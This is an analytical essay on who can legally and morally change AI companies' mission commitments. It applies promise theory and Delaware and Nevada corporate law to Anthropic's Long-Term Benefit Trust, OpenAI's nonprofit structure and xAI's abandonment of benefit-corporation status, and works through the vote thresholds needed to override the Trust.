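# Who Can Change an AI Lab's Mission: Amendment and Override Clauses as Powers of Release

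## What a release is, and why an amendment clause can act like one

The main examples of companies that have publicly committed to developing advanced artificial intelligence for the good of humanity, and have written that aim into their legal documents, are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both also have a mission safeguard, a rule or body meant to keep the company to its aim. Anthropic's is a trust whose trustees elect most of the board of directors, and OpenAI's is a nonprofit that controls the business. The companies' legal documents also contain amendment clauses, which set out who may change the documents and by what vote. People with enough votes can therefore weaken or delete the commitment, and humanity at large has no vote. A corporate lawyer would see such a change as mostly a matter of procedure, but a moral philosopher would also ask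 whether the voters had any standing to release the company from its commitment.

### A promise to guard a house

Suppose A promises B to guard B's house while B spends a month abroad. A belongs to a small business partnership, and in the second week the other partners vote that A may stop, because they want A back at work. They control A's hours and pay, so A may well go home. But A still owes B a guarded house, because B took no part in the vote and never asked the partners to decide for B. If B instead telephones and tells A not to bother any more, the duty ends, whatever the partners think.

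A is the promisor, who makes the promise. B is the promisee, who receives it and is owed performance. B's telephone call is a release, an act by which the promisee, or someone the promisee has authorized, ends the promisor's duty. If B had told the partners before leaving, "You decide how long A is needed," the same vote would have released A, and the house would be unguarded either way.

### Why the power belongs to the promisee

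The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the modern version of the standard view in his 1955 article "Are There Any Natural Rights?". He wrote that a promise gives the promisee a "temporary authority or sovereignty" over one matter in the promisor's life (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises*, 2008). Hart thought that to have a right is to have this kind of control. Pomona College's *A Choice Theory of Rights* (2024) explains to students that, in Hart's view, the holder of a right can either insist on the other party's duty or waive it.

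Joseph Raz, who took up Hart's idea in the 1970s, treated promising as one of several "normative powers", abilities to create or cancel duties by acts meant to do so. On Raz's account, a person has such a power only if their having it is valuable. Promising qualifies because people who can bind themselves to others can cooperate and plan together. It is harder to find a comparable value in letting A's partners cancel what A owes B, since B could then count on A only as long as the partners found it convenient.

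*A simple theory of promising* (Owens, 2006) gives the fullest argument, starting with a comparison of promises and predictions. Someone who predicts that he will join a demonstration on Saturday must be sincere, have decent grounds, and warn the organizer if things change, but he doesn't have to turn up unless he has promised to. Owens argues that if promises existed only to supply information about what people will do, this difference would be a mystery, because a confident prediction can be as informative as a promise and a timely warning would repair most of the harm. He concludes that a promise also gives the promisee the right to decide. If someone has promised you a lift home, you decide whether he must drive you, and you may hold him to it for good reasons or bad ones. He would not have given you that authority if he had kept the right to change his mind and send a warning. So if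 A's partners vote and A then writes to B about it, B is better informed, but A still owes B the guarding.

Philosophers disagree about why promises bind. David Hume traced the duty to a social convention, and T. M. Scanlon to the expectations that promises raise in other people. The dispute has little bearing on release, since Scanlon, too, holds that the promisee's consent releases the promisor.

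### Two things that resemble a release

A promisor can break a promise without consequence. If B is at sea and never learns that A went home, A will face no complaint, lawsuit or loss of reputation, and to an outsider the month will look the same as if B had released A. Yet A still had the duty all month and failed to fulfill it. If B finds out later, B may forgive A, but forgiveness deals with a wrong that has already happened, while a release means there is no wrong to forgive. Molina (2023), in *Promises, Commitments, and the Nature of Obligation*, counts the right to forgive, like the standing to demand performance, among the marks of being owed something. The partners cannot forgive A on B's behalf any more than they can release A.

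A promise may also include its own exception. If A says, "I will guard the house unless my partners call me back," and leaves when they do, A has kept the promise. No one has released A, because the duty never covered that situation. How much the promise gives B depends on how broad the exception is. "Unless there is an emergency at the firm" still leaves B with a solid commitment, but "unless I change my mind" leaves B with so little that Owens would not call it a promise.

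Molina disagrees with the tradition here, arguing that people can end some of their own real obligations at will. Molina calls these obligations "commitments" to distinguish them from promises. Only the promisee can release someone from a promise, but the person under a commitment can also end it. The main example is sexual fidelity between partners. Paula owes it to John, and he may fairly blame her if she is unfaithful, yet she can end the obligation by telling him that she is ending it, provided she tells him before she stops complying. Molina adds that both parties must have agreed to this kind of arrangement. This condition matters for any company that treats its amendment clause as a power to end its own obligation, because the clause might be a term of the promise or a private rule of the promisor's that the promisee never accepted, like the voting rules of A's partnership.

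### The two missions and their promisee

Anthropic's mission clause, which states its public purpose, is in its certificate of incorporation, the founding document filed with the state of Delaware. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure US law requires before a company sells shares to the public, gives the purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", undertaken "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

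The clause has not always read that way. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) read versions of the certificate that Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from Delaware and found that the stated aim in 2021 was "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit instead. The new wording is arguably broader, and it would be odd to call the revision a betrayal, but the company needed only its internal procedures to make it.

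OpenAI's stated mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Its 2018 Charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Despite its name, the Charter is a statement of principles, not a certificate of incorporation.

Both sentences name humanity and no narrower group, such as customers or stockholders, so the obvious candidate for promisee is humanity as a whole. The wording does not quite prove this, because a promise can benefit someone other than the promisee. Hart imagined a man who promises a friend to look after the friend's mother. The mother gets the benefit, but the friend holds the right, and only the friend can waive it. Likewise, a company could promise its investors or its employees that it will benefit humanity, and humanity would then be in the mother's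 position. Humanity is the promisee only if we read the companies as speaking to the public as well as about it. That reading is reasonable, since both companies published their statements to the world at large, but it leaves a difficulty about acceptance. Owens holds that a promise is valid only if the promisee accepts it. He allows that silence usually counts as consent, because people normally regard a promise as a benefit, but he has in mind one person who hears the offer and could turn it down.

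Some deny that these sentences are promises. On Owens's account, a promisor must mean to take on an obligation, and a company that describes its purpose may only be announcing what it intends. Anthropic's prospectus uses the language of effort, saying that the company will "strive" to help bring humanity safely through the arrival of very powerful AI. Google set a precedent when it included "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, notes that those words had no legal force and that critics accuse Google of abandoning them.

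However, Anthropic put its mission into a document with legal force and built a trust to protect it, which is more than people usually do for a mere intention. Even if the missions are only intentions, and nobody needs to release the companies from them, the companies still owe the public honest notice. Owens thinks that anyone who announces an intention to people who rely on it must be sincere and warn them if the plan changes.

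### Legal power, mere ability and moral authority

An amendment can be legally valid and still fail to release anyone. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1913) drew the distinctions that show why in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*. He complained that lawyers used the word "power" both for the physical or mental capacity to do something and for legal power, which is the ability to change people's legal relations by a voluntary act. He separated both from a privilege, which is the absence of a duty to refrain. In his example, X owns land and has contracted with Y not to sell it to Z. X still has the legal power to sell, so if X completes the sale, Z gets the land. But X has no privilege to sell with respect to Y, and breaks a duty to Y by doing so.

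If stockholders with enough votes delete the words about humanity from a company's certificate, the deletion takes effect, just as the sale to Z does. The directors no longer have a legal duty to weigh that purpose, and a judge has nothing in the certificate to enforce. In practice the company is as free as if humanity had released it. But if there was a promise, the company has only done to humanity what X did to Y.

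De facto release power is the practical ability to make a commitment stop constraining the company, whether or not the holder has the moral authority to release the company from it. A legal power to amend is one form of this power, and the easiest to find because it is written down. Directors can also have this power without being able to amend anything. If they ignore the mission and nobody can sue or remove them, the commitment no longer constrains the company, even though its text is unchanged.

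Hohfeld's account of agents shows how a vote could be a true release. An agent can sell a principal's property or discharge a debt owed to the principal because the principal granted the power to do so. B granted the partners this kind of power by telling them, "You decide." For a stockholder vote to release an AI company from a promise to humanity, the voters would need a similar grant from humanity, or from a body entitled to act for it.

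### The legal forms

Founders create a corporation by filing a *certificate of incorporation*, also called a charter, with a state. The charter sets the classes of stock and the votes that go with each. Amending it ordinarily requires approval from both the board and the stockholders.

The *board* is the group of directors who oversee the company and choose its chief executive. Stockholders elect the directors and can remove them. In a *stockholder vote*, votes are counted per share rather than per person, and the certificate may give some shares more votes than others. For example, a share of Anthropic's Class A stock carries one vote, while a Class N share ordinarily carries none.

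A *public benefit corporation* (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit specified in its certificate. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both PBCs. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter to explain the form's purpose to Ortutay. Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that the directors would have breached their duties to stockholders by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong owner for a public forum. Directors of a PBC could have considered more than the price. But the form gives the public no power over directors. When Anthropic introduced its trust in 2023, it said it wanted something more than PBC status because only stockholders have the right to elect,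 remove and sue directors.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) is a *purpose trust*. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for named beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees misbehave. A purpose trust serves an aim instead, so it has no beneficiaries who can sue. The Trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, which its trustees use to elect a majority of Anthropic's board. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, outside lawyers who helped design the Trust, report in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it can be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough.

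They also describe how a supermajority of stockholders, meaning a voting threshold above one half, could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Such a change is an override. Anthropic called the provision a "failsafe", needed because the Trust was an experiment that might go wrong, and its lawyers add that it protects stockholders' interests. Both are sensible reasons for the provision, but neither amounts to consent from the public.

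A *nonprofit parent* is a nonprofit that controls another company. A nonprofit has no stockholders and may not pay its profits to owners, and its board must use the nonprofit's assets for its stated purpose. The OpenAI Foundation is the parent of OpenAI's for-profit company and controls it by appointing its directors. The people to watch are therefore the nonprofit's board members and anyone who can replace or overrule them.

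### Questions to put to each company

- What did the company commit to, in which document, and in what words? Ortutay's experts think that Anthropic's wording leaves it wide leeway in judging whether it benefits society, and a loose commitment may need no amending.
- Who can change the commitment, or the safeguard around it, and how many votes would that take?
- Who can object, and can they do more than complain? B could telephone A, or take A to court over a contract. Members of the public may have no equivalent.
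- Who authorized the people with the votes to decide? Founders and investors can give one another legal powers over a company, but a release needs authority that comes from the promisee.

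## Listing the documents that hold a mission and the default rules for changing them

An AI company's commitment is rarely contained in one document. Anthropic's mission clause, for example, is in its certificate of incorporation, but the rules for changing the Trust that protects it are also in a trust agreement and other contracts. To find out who can change the commitment, a researcher needs a list of every document that holds part of it and the people who would have to agree to a change. If a document gives no rule, state law supplies one. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware's rules matter most.

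### Making the inventory

The first step is to identify the legal entity that made the commitment and the state whose law governs it. One brand can cover a nonprofit, an operating company and a holding company, each with its own documents, so a brand name is not enough to identify the entity.

The next items to list are the documents themselves, in every version. Delaware supplies copies of certificates to the public, which is how Willison traced the rewording of Anthropic's mission. A company's web page about its mission would not have shown the change.

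The researcher then checks each document for references to other documents. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) did this in *Anthropic's corporate structure* with the certificate Anthropic had shortly before it sold shares to the public. The certificate relied on a "Voting Agreement" to define "Founders", so that agreement had to exist and was probably already in force, although outsiders could not read it.

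For each document, the inventory records who can propose a change, who votes on it, who must be told about it and whether the text is public. The table gives the usual answers. For certificates, bylaws and nonprofit articles, these are Delaware's default rules, and a company's own documents can add to most of them.

| Document | Who proposes a change | Who votes | Who must hear of it | Is the text public? |
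|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate of incorporation | The board | Holders of a majority of the voting stock, plus a majority of any class whose rights the change harms | Stockholders, and the state office that files it | Yes, from the state |
| Bylaws (internal rules on meetings, officers and so on) | Stockholders, or the board if the certificate allows | The same people | Usually nobody outside the company | Usually only if the company is publicly traded |
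| Trust agreement | Whoever the agreement names | Trustees, stockholders or both, as agreed | The parties | Usually not |
| Stockholder agreements (on voting or investors' rights) | Usually any party | The parties, by whatever fraction they agreed | The parties | Usually not, though publicly traded companies must file important ones |
| Nonprofit articles | The nonprofit's board | A majority of the whole board, plus any members to whom the articles give a vote | The state office that files it | Yes, from the state |
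| Undertaking to a regulator | The company or the regulator | Normally both must agree | The regulator | Often |
| Voluntary policy, such as a safety policy | Management | Whoever the policy names, often only executives or the board | Nobody, unless the policy promises notice | Usually, but old versions can disappear |

The lower rows matter a good deal for OpenAI. Its nonprofit's 2015 certificate, which The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* reproduces in part, declares the nonprofit's property "irrevocably dedicated" to advancing safe AI research. By default, a majority of the nonprofit's board could amend even that sentence. Any real irrevocability has to come from outside the certificate, chiefly from charity law and the state attorneys general who enforce it. According to The Fletcher School, OpenAI and California's attorney general signed a document in October 2025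 describing the company's new structure, and Delaware's attorney general endorsed it. A researcher who read only OpenAI's certificates would miss that document.

### Delaware's two consents

Section 242 of Delaware's corporation law, in the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, governs changes to a certificate. It allows a company to "change, substitute, enlarge or diminish" its purposes, so a mission clause is never permanent. An amendment normally goes through four steps:

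1. The board adopts a resolution that sets out the amendment and declares it advisable.
2. The board puts the amendment to a stockholder meeting and sends out the text or a summary beforehand.
3. Holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock approve it. Outstanding shares are those that the company has issued and that investors still hold.
4. The company files the amendment with the state, and it takes effect.

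An amendment needs the separate consent of the board and the stockholders. H2O's *DGCL Sec. 242*, part of an online law casebook, explains that stockholders cannot initiate an amendment and that none can pass against the board's will. If holders of 99% of the votes wanted to delete the word "humanity", they would still need the directors to propose it. Even if the directors favored the deletion unanimously, it could still fail for lack of stockholder votes. The directors can also abandon an amendment after the stockholders approve it and before it takes effect, if the board's resolution reserved that right.

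A body like Anthropic's Trust has some power over the mission clause because the directors it elects can refuse to propose an amendment, even though its stock counts for little in a general stockholder vote. At most companies, the board's consent is less independent of the stockholders' consent, since the ordinary stockholders elect the whole board. Someone with most of the votes can replace reluctant directors and then obtain both consents.

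The stockholder majority is a majority of all outstanding voting stock, not just of the votes cast. If a company has 100 million votes outstanding, and holders cast 40 million for an amendment and 15 million against, the amendment fails because it needed more than 50 million. Not voting therefore has the same effect as voting no. Some changes to the number of shares depend on the votes cast instead, and the parties to a case in the Delaware courts disagreed about which count applied to theirs. The latest revision of section 242, in the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code*, took effect in August 2026. It concerns those share-number votes and does not alter the rule for changing a company's purposes.

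Private companies often act without a stockholder meeting. Delaware law ordinarily lets holders with enough votes sign written consents instead, and the other stockholders may find out only afterward.

By default, Delaware law gives a class of stock its own vote on any amendment that would change its powers, preferences or special rights for the worse, even if the class has no vote on other matters. The trustees hold all of Anthropic's Class T stock, so they would get a separate vote on a proposal to remove that stock's right to elect directors. The mission clause, which the Trust exists to serve, has no comparable protection by default because it is not a right belonging to any class. Anthropic's documents modify these default rules with special supermajority thresholds.

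Section 242 also protects supermajority rules in the certificate. If the certificate requires a higher vote for some action, only that higher vote can change the requirement. Otherwise, holders of 51% could repeal an 85% rule and then do what it had forbidden. For a supermajority rule in a contract or a policy, protection against change depends on that document's own amendment terms.

### How leaving PBC status became easier

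Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's certificate of incorporation to name at least one specific public benefit and identify the company as a PBC in its heading. Section 365 sets a lenient standard for directors balancing that benefit against other interests. An informed director without a conflict of interest meets it unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve the decision. Directors owe no duty to the people the benefit is meant for, and only sizable stockholders can sue over the balancing.

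A company stops being a PBC by deleting these provisions from its certificate. It can also remain a PBC and switch to a different benefit, since the statute lets it choose the benefit. For the first seven years of the PBC law, either change needed more than an ordinary majority.

H2O's *Public Benefit Corporations* records that the law took effect on August 1, 2013. At that time, a company needed approval from two-thirds of the outstanding shares of every class to stop being a public benefit corporation, including classes that had no vote on ordinary matters. In 2015 the legislature kept the two-thirds threshold but counted only stock entitled to vote, and in 2020 it abolished the two-thirds requirement. The table below applies each rule to an imaginary company with 60 million voting shares and 40 million nonvoting shares.

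| Rule from | Vote needed to leave | In the example | Blocking share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Two-thirds of each class, voting or not | 40 million voting and about 26.7 million nonvoting shares | Anything above a third of either class |
| 2015 | Two-thirds of the voting stock | 40 million voting shares | Anything above a third of the voting stock |
| 2020 | A majority of the voting stock | More than 30 million voting shares | Half of the voting stock |

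Suppose a charity held 14 million of the nonvoting shares because it cared about the mission. In 2014 its 35% of the class would have been enough to keep the company a PBC by itself, but from 2015 it would have had no say in the decision.

In the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017), section 363 was still headed "Certain amendments and mergers; votes required". In *Public Benefit Corporations* (2020), it dealt only with nonprofits, which may not merge with a PBC. Section 361 applies ordinary corporate law wherever the PBC rules set no different requirement, so the majority vote in section 242 now governs. The legislature made this change because investors are more willing to try a status that they can later give up. It also lowered the vote for becoming a PBC, which had started at 90% of every class.

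Anthropic's earliest certificate dates from 2021, and OpenAI's for-profit company became a PBC in 2025. Neither company has ever had the statutory two-thirds protection, so any requirement stricter than a majority vote has to come from the company's own documents.

### xAI's exit

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and maker of the chatbot Grok, gave up its benefit status under a stricter law than Delaware's, and hardly anyone noticed. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a page from Nevada's business register, dates the company's formation to March 9, 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026), part of the nonprofit's comparison of AI companies, reports that xAI began as an ordinary for-profit and amended its articles in April 2023 to become a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a PBC. Gizmodo covered the new status and grouped xAI with OpenAI and Anthropic.

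xAI's stated purpose was to create "a material positive impact on society and the environment". Those words match the definition of general public benefit in the Nevada Revised Statutes' *Benefit Corporations*, so xAI promised little beyond what Nevada law requires of every benefit corporation.

In May 2024 xAI amended its articles again and ended its benefit corporation status. Under Nevada law, such an amendment must delete the statement that the company is a benefit corporation. It must also win at least two-thirds of the votes in every class and series of stock, including shares that normally can't vote. The usual requirements, including board approval, still apply.

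The directors could therefore have stopped the change, and so could anyone holding more than a third of a single series of stock. Startups usually create a new series each time they raise money, so a fairly small investor might have had a veto. If xAI followed the statute, the holders of at least two-thirds of every series agreed. The public had no vote, and the benefit-corporation chapter did not require xAI to announce the result.

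An outsider could still have found out, because amendments go on the state's register. A missing report would also have been a clue, since Nevada benefit corporations must post annual benefit reports on their websites. A Delaware PBC, by contrast, must report to its stockholders every two years but need not publish the report unless its certificate or bylaws require that. The Fletcher School says PBCs in general must report to the public every year, which is wrong for Delaware companies such as OpenAI's.

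The legal advocacy group LASST disclosed on August 25, 2025 that xAI had given up its benefit corporation status about fifteen months earlier. The Future of Life Institute notes that xAI had continued to call itself a Nevada benefit corporation in court, first in November 2024, when it sued OpenAI, and most recently in May 2025. *From Algorithms to Altruism*, a legal article on JD Supra, also describes xAI as a current benefit corporation, though it was probably written after the change, since it mentions OpenAI's reported plans to become one.

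In Nevada, a merger that ends a company's benefit status needs the same two-thirds vote in every class and series. That vote was not required when Musk's rocket company SpaceX took over xAI in early 2026, because xAI had dropped its benefit status more than a year and a half earlier. At the trial of his case against OpenAI, Musk testified that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk" and agreed that this was true of xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

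The company took the name SpaceXAI in July 2026 (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). Later that month it sued Minnesota's attorney general under the name xAI, LLC (Pearl, 2026, *Grok Creator SpaceXAI Sues Minnesota AG to Stop Ban on Nudification*). An LLC is not a corporation, so it cannot be a benefit corporation under the Nevada chapter. Its parent, SpaceX, is incorporated in Texas, according to SpaceX's registration statement. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that SpaceX went public in June 2026, that Musk has about 84% of its votes, and that it is now in merger talks with Tesla. An inventory of xAI from 2023 would therefore be wrong about the entity, its parent's state of incorporation and who holds the votes.

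### Where inventories go wrong

Researchers who read only the certificate can greatly overestimate a safeguard's strength. In Anthropic's pre-sale certificate, loops found a way to convert the Trust's Class T stock into ordinary stock, but it required the consent of the Trust and supermajorities of several other classes. Nothing in the certificate let stockholders override the trustees. Yet Morley and colleagues had described such an override, and had said that the amendment routes were in the trust agreement and related contracts as well as the certificate. Knowing that an override existed, loops inferred that it was in the trust agreement, which was then unpublished and which the Trust had no duty to file.

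Private agreements can also change what a public document means in practice. The Voting Agreement might have bound the Trust in its choice of directors, as loops points out, and an investors' rights agreement probably gave extra powers to the director whom the preferred stockholders elected. An earlier certificate had required approval from that director, or from 61% of the board, for matters listed in a private agreement. An inventory should record an unread agreement as "exists, terms unknown", because readers will assume there is nothing to find if the row is missing.

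Counting errors are more common when shares carry different votes. In the imaginary company above, a reporter who divided by all 100 million shares would think that deleting the mission took more than 50 million. It takes just over 30 million voting shares. An investor with 25 million voting shares owns a quarter of the company but has almost 42% of the votes. It is easy to make this mistake with Anthropic, whose Class N stock ordinarily has no vote. The certificate alone is also not enough to count the votes, because the Delaware Code requires it to list the shares a company may issue, and the vote depends on the shares it has issued. The size of a holding does not show its power either. In September 2026 Anthropic merged the Trust's 1,000 Class T shares into one, and that share still elected four of the seven directors.

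A vacant board seat can change who decides on an amendment. The Trust's four seats, out of seven, would have let its directors refuse the board's consent to an amendment. But in October 2026 one of those four seats was empty, which left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by stockholders. If the directors had split along those lines, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom the common stockholders had elected, would have broken the tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

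## Counting the votes that could change Anthropic's Trust before it went public

From the day the Trust was set up, Anthropic's stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent. Outsiders had trouble finding out how many votes that would take, and the answer changed in November 2025.

### The Trust as Anthropic designed it

Anthropic had planned a body like the Trust since 2021, when the documents for an early fundraising round provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee". The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and in the meantime Anthropic had lawyers look for weaknesses in the design. The Trust replaced the committee in 2023.

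The Trust has seats for five voting trustees, who are not allowed to have a financial stake in the company. Anthropic's board picked the first five after a yearlong search. They included Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, and Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation. Serving trustees choose new ones, but must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Terms last one year. Morley and colleagues compare the arrangement to a hospital board whose members choose their own successors.

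The Trust's purpose mirrors the company's, so the trustees must see that Anthropic balances profit, the interests of people its conduct affects, and the long-term benefit of humanity. A trustee who gave no weight to stockholders' returns would depart from that purpose. Trustees may ask the company for information and resources, but it can refuse some requests, for example to protect customers' confidential information.

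The trustees' main power comes from the Class T stock, which lets them elect and remove directors. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) reports that this stock pays no dividends and would receive nothing if the company were wound up. The trustees could at first elect one of five directors, then two, then three. Each increase came on a fixed date or after Anthropic had raised a set amount of money, whichever was earlier. A reader's comment under the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes the definition of the "Final Phase-In Date", when the last increase took effect, as the earlier of May 24, 2027 and eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion. The money came in early, and the Trust gained its majority in November 2024. The board later grew to seven seats, of which the Trust could fill four.

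The Class T stock also gives the trustees advance notice of some company actions, including five calendar days' notice of a transfer of stock carrying half or more of the total votes. loops adds that the company must give notice before it transfers a sufficiently capable AI model. Notice gives the trustees time to ask their directors to stop the transaction, but does not let the trustees veto it.

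Fried and Reiter contradict themselves on whether the Trust also had a veto over the mission clause. In their main text, they describe only a right to notice of certain transactions, which do not include changes to the mission. In their table comparing Anthropic with OpenAI, they list a veto. The main text fits better with what Zach Stein-Perlman found in the certificate in 2024. The special voting rules there covered the Trust's stock and the amendment rules themselves, but not the article containing the mission. If that is right, the mission clause had weaker formal protection than the Trust did and depended mainly on the directors the Trust elected.

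### Three routes to an amendment

Morley and colleagues say that one set of amendment rules applies to the trust agreement, the certificate and the main contracts between the Trust and the company. The rules cover any change that could materially alter the Trust or its rights.

| Who must agree | When the route was open |
|---|---|
| The trustees and the stockholders | Throughout |
| The trustees and the directors | Until the Trust could elect most of the board |
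| A supermajority of stockholders, without the trustees | Throughout, with a threshold that rose over time |

The lawyers do not explain why the second route closed, but it was probably because trustees and directors would no longer have checked each other. Once the trustees could choose most of the board, they could have rewritten the Trust with directors they had chosen, and the ordinary stockholders would have had no say.

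The third route is an override, a "failsafe" that Anthropic justified by saying the Trust was experimental. The company wanted a structure that people could not easily get around when the stakes were high, but it thought it "rare to get something like this right on the first try". It expected most changes to go through the trustees. The threshold for an override rose because experience would leave fewer mistakes to fix and more powerful AI would make the commitment more important.

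An untested design is a better reason for a temporary override than a permanent one, because the power to bypass the trustees could lapse after some years of testing. Nobody has described an end date for Anthropic's override, and the certificate's higher threshold had none. The lawyers' other reason, protecting stockholders' interests, better explains a permanent override, since stockholders would want that protection for as long as they held stock.

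### The thresholds

For the first year, neither Anthropic nor its lawyers published the vote thresholds. Stein-Perlman obtained the certificate from Delaware in June 2024 and published them on his website, AI Lab Watch, in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. To change the Trust's provisions, stockholders had to meet the certificate's "Transfer Approval Threshold", either in a single count of all the general votes or in separate counts by class, each of which the proposal had to pass.

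| | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Single count:** all general votes | At least 75% | At least 85% |
| **Class counts:** founders' voting common stock | A majority | At least 75% |
| and Series A preferred stock | A majority | At least 50% |
| and all other voting preferred stock | A majority | At least 75% |

Preferred stock is the kind startups usually sell to investors, and Series A is the stock sold in the funding round of that name. The higher thresholds applied from the first anniversary of the Final Phase-In Date, though the requirement for Series A stock loosened very slightly then, from more than half to exactly half.

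The counts excluded non-voting preferred stock, and the single count also excluded the Trust's Class T stock. Common stock held by employees or anyone else outside the founding group counted toward the 75% or 85%, but not toward the class counts.

### A worked example

An imaginary company with these rules has 100 million shares, and each voting share carries one vote. The holdings below are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

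| Assumed holder | Shares (millions) | Part of all stock | Part of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders (common) | 14 | 14% | 20% |
| Employees and others (common) | 16 | 16% | 22.9% |
| Series A investors | 10 | 10% | 14.3% |
| Other investors with votes | 30 | 30% | 42.9% |
| Investors without votes | 30 | 30% | None |

Only the 70 million voting shares count. Under the 85% rule, a proposal needs 59.5 million votes, so holders of more than 10.5 million shares can block it. The founders have 14 million and can block it by themselves. Someone who included the non-voting stock would put the founders at 14%, just short of the 15% they seem to need, and wrongly conclude that the other stockholders could outvote them.

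Assume also that one investment fund owns 9 million of the 30 million shares in the "other investors with votes" row. The next table compares its position with the founders'.

| | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed in the single count | 52.5 million | 59.5 million |
| Blocking share in the single count | Above 17.5 million | Above 10.5 million |
| Can the founders block the single count? | No | Yes |
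| Can the fund block the single count? | No | No |
| Fewest votes that can pass the class counts | Just over 27 million | 38 million |
| Can the founders block the class counts? | Yes | Yes |
| Can the fund block the class counts? | No | Yes |

An opponent must be able to block both methods, because the other side needs only one of them. The fund has 30% of its class. From November 2025 this is enough to defeat the class counts, because blocking them takes just over a quarter of the class instead of half. The fund still can't protect the Trust alone, since everyone else together has 61 million votes and can win the single count. The founders can block both methods by themselves. They could not before the switch, because the other stockholders had 56 million votes, enough to pass the old 75% count even if every founder opposed it.

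The class counts can also be met with a smaller share of all votes than the headline percentages. Until November 2025, slightly more than 7 million founders' shares, 5 million Series A shares and 15 million other preferred shares would have been enough, together less than 39% of the votes. Under the later rule, 38 million votes, or about 54%, are enough. A change to the certificate itself would still need a majority of the voting stock under Delaware's default rule, which here means more than 35 million votes, but no such default applies to a trust agreement.

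Fundraising can remove a block without an amendment. If the imaginary company sells 25 million new voting shares to outside investors, the founders' 14 million shares fall to 14.7% of 95 million votes, and the other stockholders can reach 85% without them.

Anthropic's founders probably also held close to the 15% of votes needed to block an 85% vote on their own. Fried and Reiter cite a February 2026 press report that valued each of the seven founders' stakes at $7 billion, when the whole company was worth $380 billion. Together the founders would have owned about 12.9% of the company. If all their shares had ordinary votes, they could have blocked the vote as long as more than about 14% of the company's stock had no vote. That is plausible because neither Amazon nor Google, two of Anthropic's biggest investors, held voting shares, and Anthropic's prospectus says the holders of its non-voting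 stock are mainly strategic business partners. Confirming it would require a list of voting stockholders, which the certificate does not contain.

### The board's part

Besides the stockholders' votes, amending the Trust's provisions in the certificate required the approval of at least 75% of the board, AI Lab Watch found. That means four directors on a board of five and six on a board of seven, because five of seven is only 71%. In both cases, any two directors could block the amendment.

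When Stein-Perlman read the certificate in June 2024, the Trust could elect only one director, whom the other four could have outvoted. In July the Trust gained the right to elect a second. From then on, its directors could have protected its provisions in the certificate even if every stockholder had wanted to change them, provided the trustees filled the seats and the directors stayed loyal.

Under an earlier rule, some decisions needed the approval of either the preferred stockholders' director or 61% of the board. The Trust's majority fell just short of 61% on both a five-member board (three directors, or 60%) and a seven-member board (four directors, or 57%). The list of affected decisions was private, and Fried and Reiter write that in theory it could have covered every major decision, leaving the Trust's directors able to block decisions but not to make them on their own.

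### Finding the override

It is hard to see how the override could have worked through the certificate, because under the 75% board rule an amendment needed the votes of directors whom the trustees could elect and remove. The trustees would also have had a separate vote as holders of the Class T stock.

Stein-Perlman noticed the mismatch and thought Anthropic's description of the failsafe would be "odd and misleading" if it referred to the certificate. He suggested that it might refer to the trust agreement instead. Two clauses also puzzled him. Read together, they seemed to let the Class T stock exist until the Trust chose to convert it, and to forbid the company from disempowering the Trust in the meantime. He called this reading "crazy" and suspected he had misunderstood something.

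In October 2026, loops reached much the same result from the newly amended certificate, with more confidence, and so concluded that the override was in the unpublished trust agreement.

The two readings are compatible if the thresholds Stein-Perlman found were necessary but not sufficient for an amendment. In that case, stockholders who reached 85% would still have needed the board and the Trust to agree to change the certificate. Or the September 2026 amendment may have removed something, since Stein-Perlman and loops read different versions.

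The lawyers said that the certificate and the trust agreement shared one set of amendment rules, including the override, and that statement remains unexplained. One possible explanation is that the trust agreement let a supermajority of stockholders replace the trustees or tell them how to vote. The new or instructed trustees could then have consented on the Trust's behalf and elected directors willing to propose the amendment. Fried and Reiter presume something like this, since they think stockholders who amended the Trust could remove both the trustees and their directors. If the rules were shared, the threshold in the trust agreement was probably 75% and later 85%, but outsiders could not check this.

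### Was the Trust powerless?

Stein-Perlman first criticized the Trust before he had seen the certificate. In AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, he argued that the public facts were consistent with a Trust that would lose its powers if it did anything stockholders disliked. He feared that a few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, could together form the supermajority.

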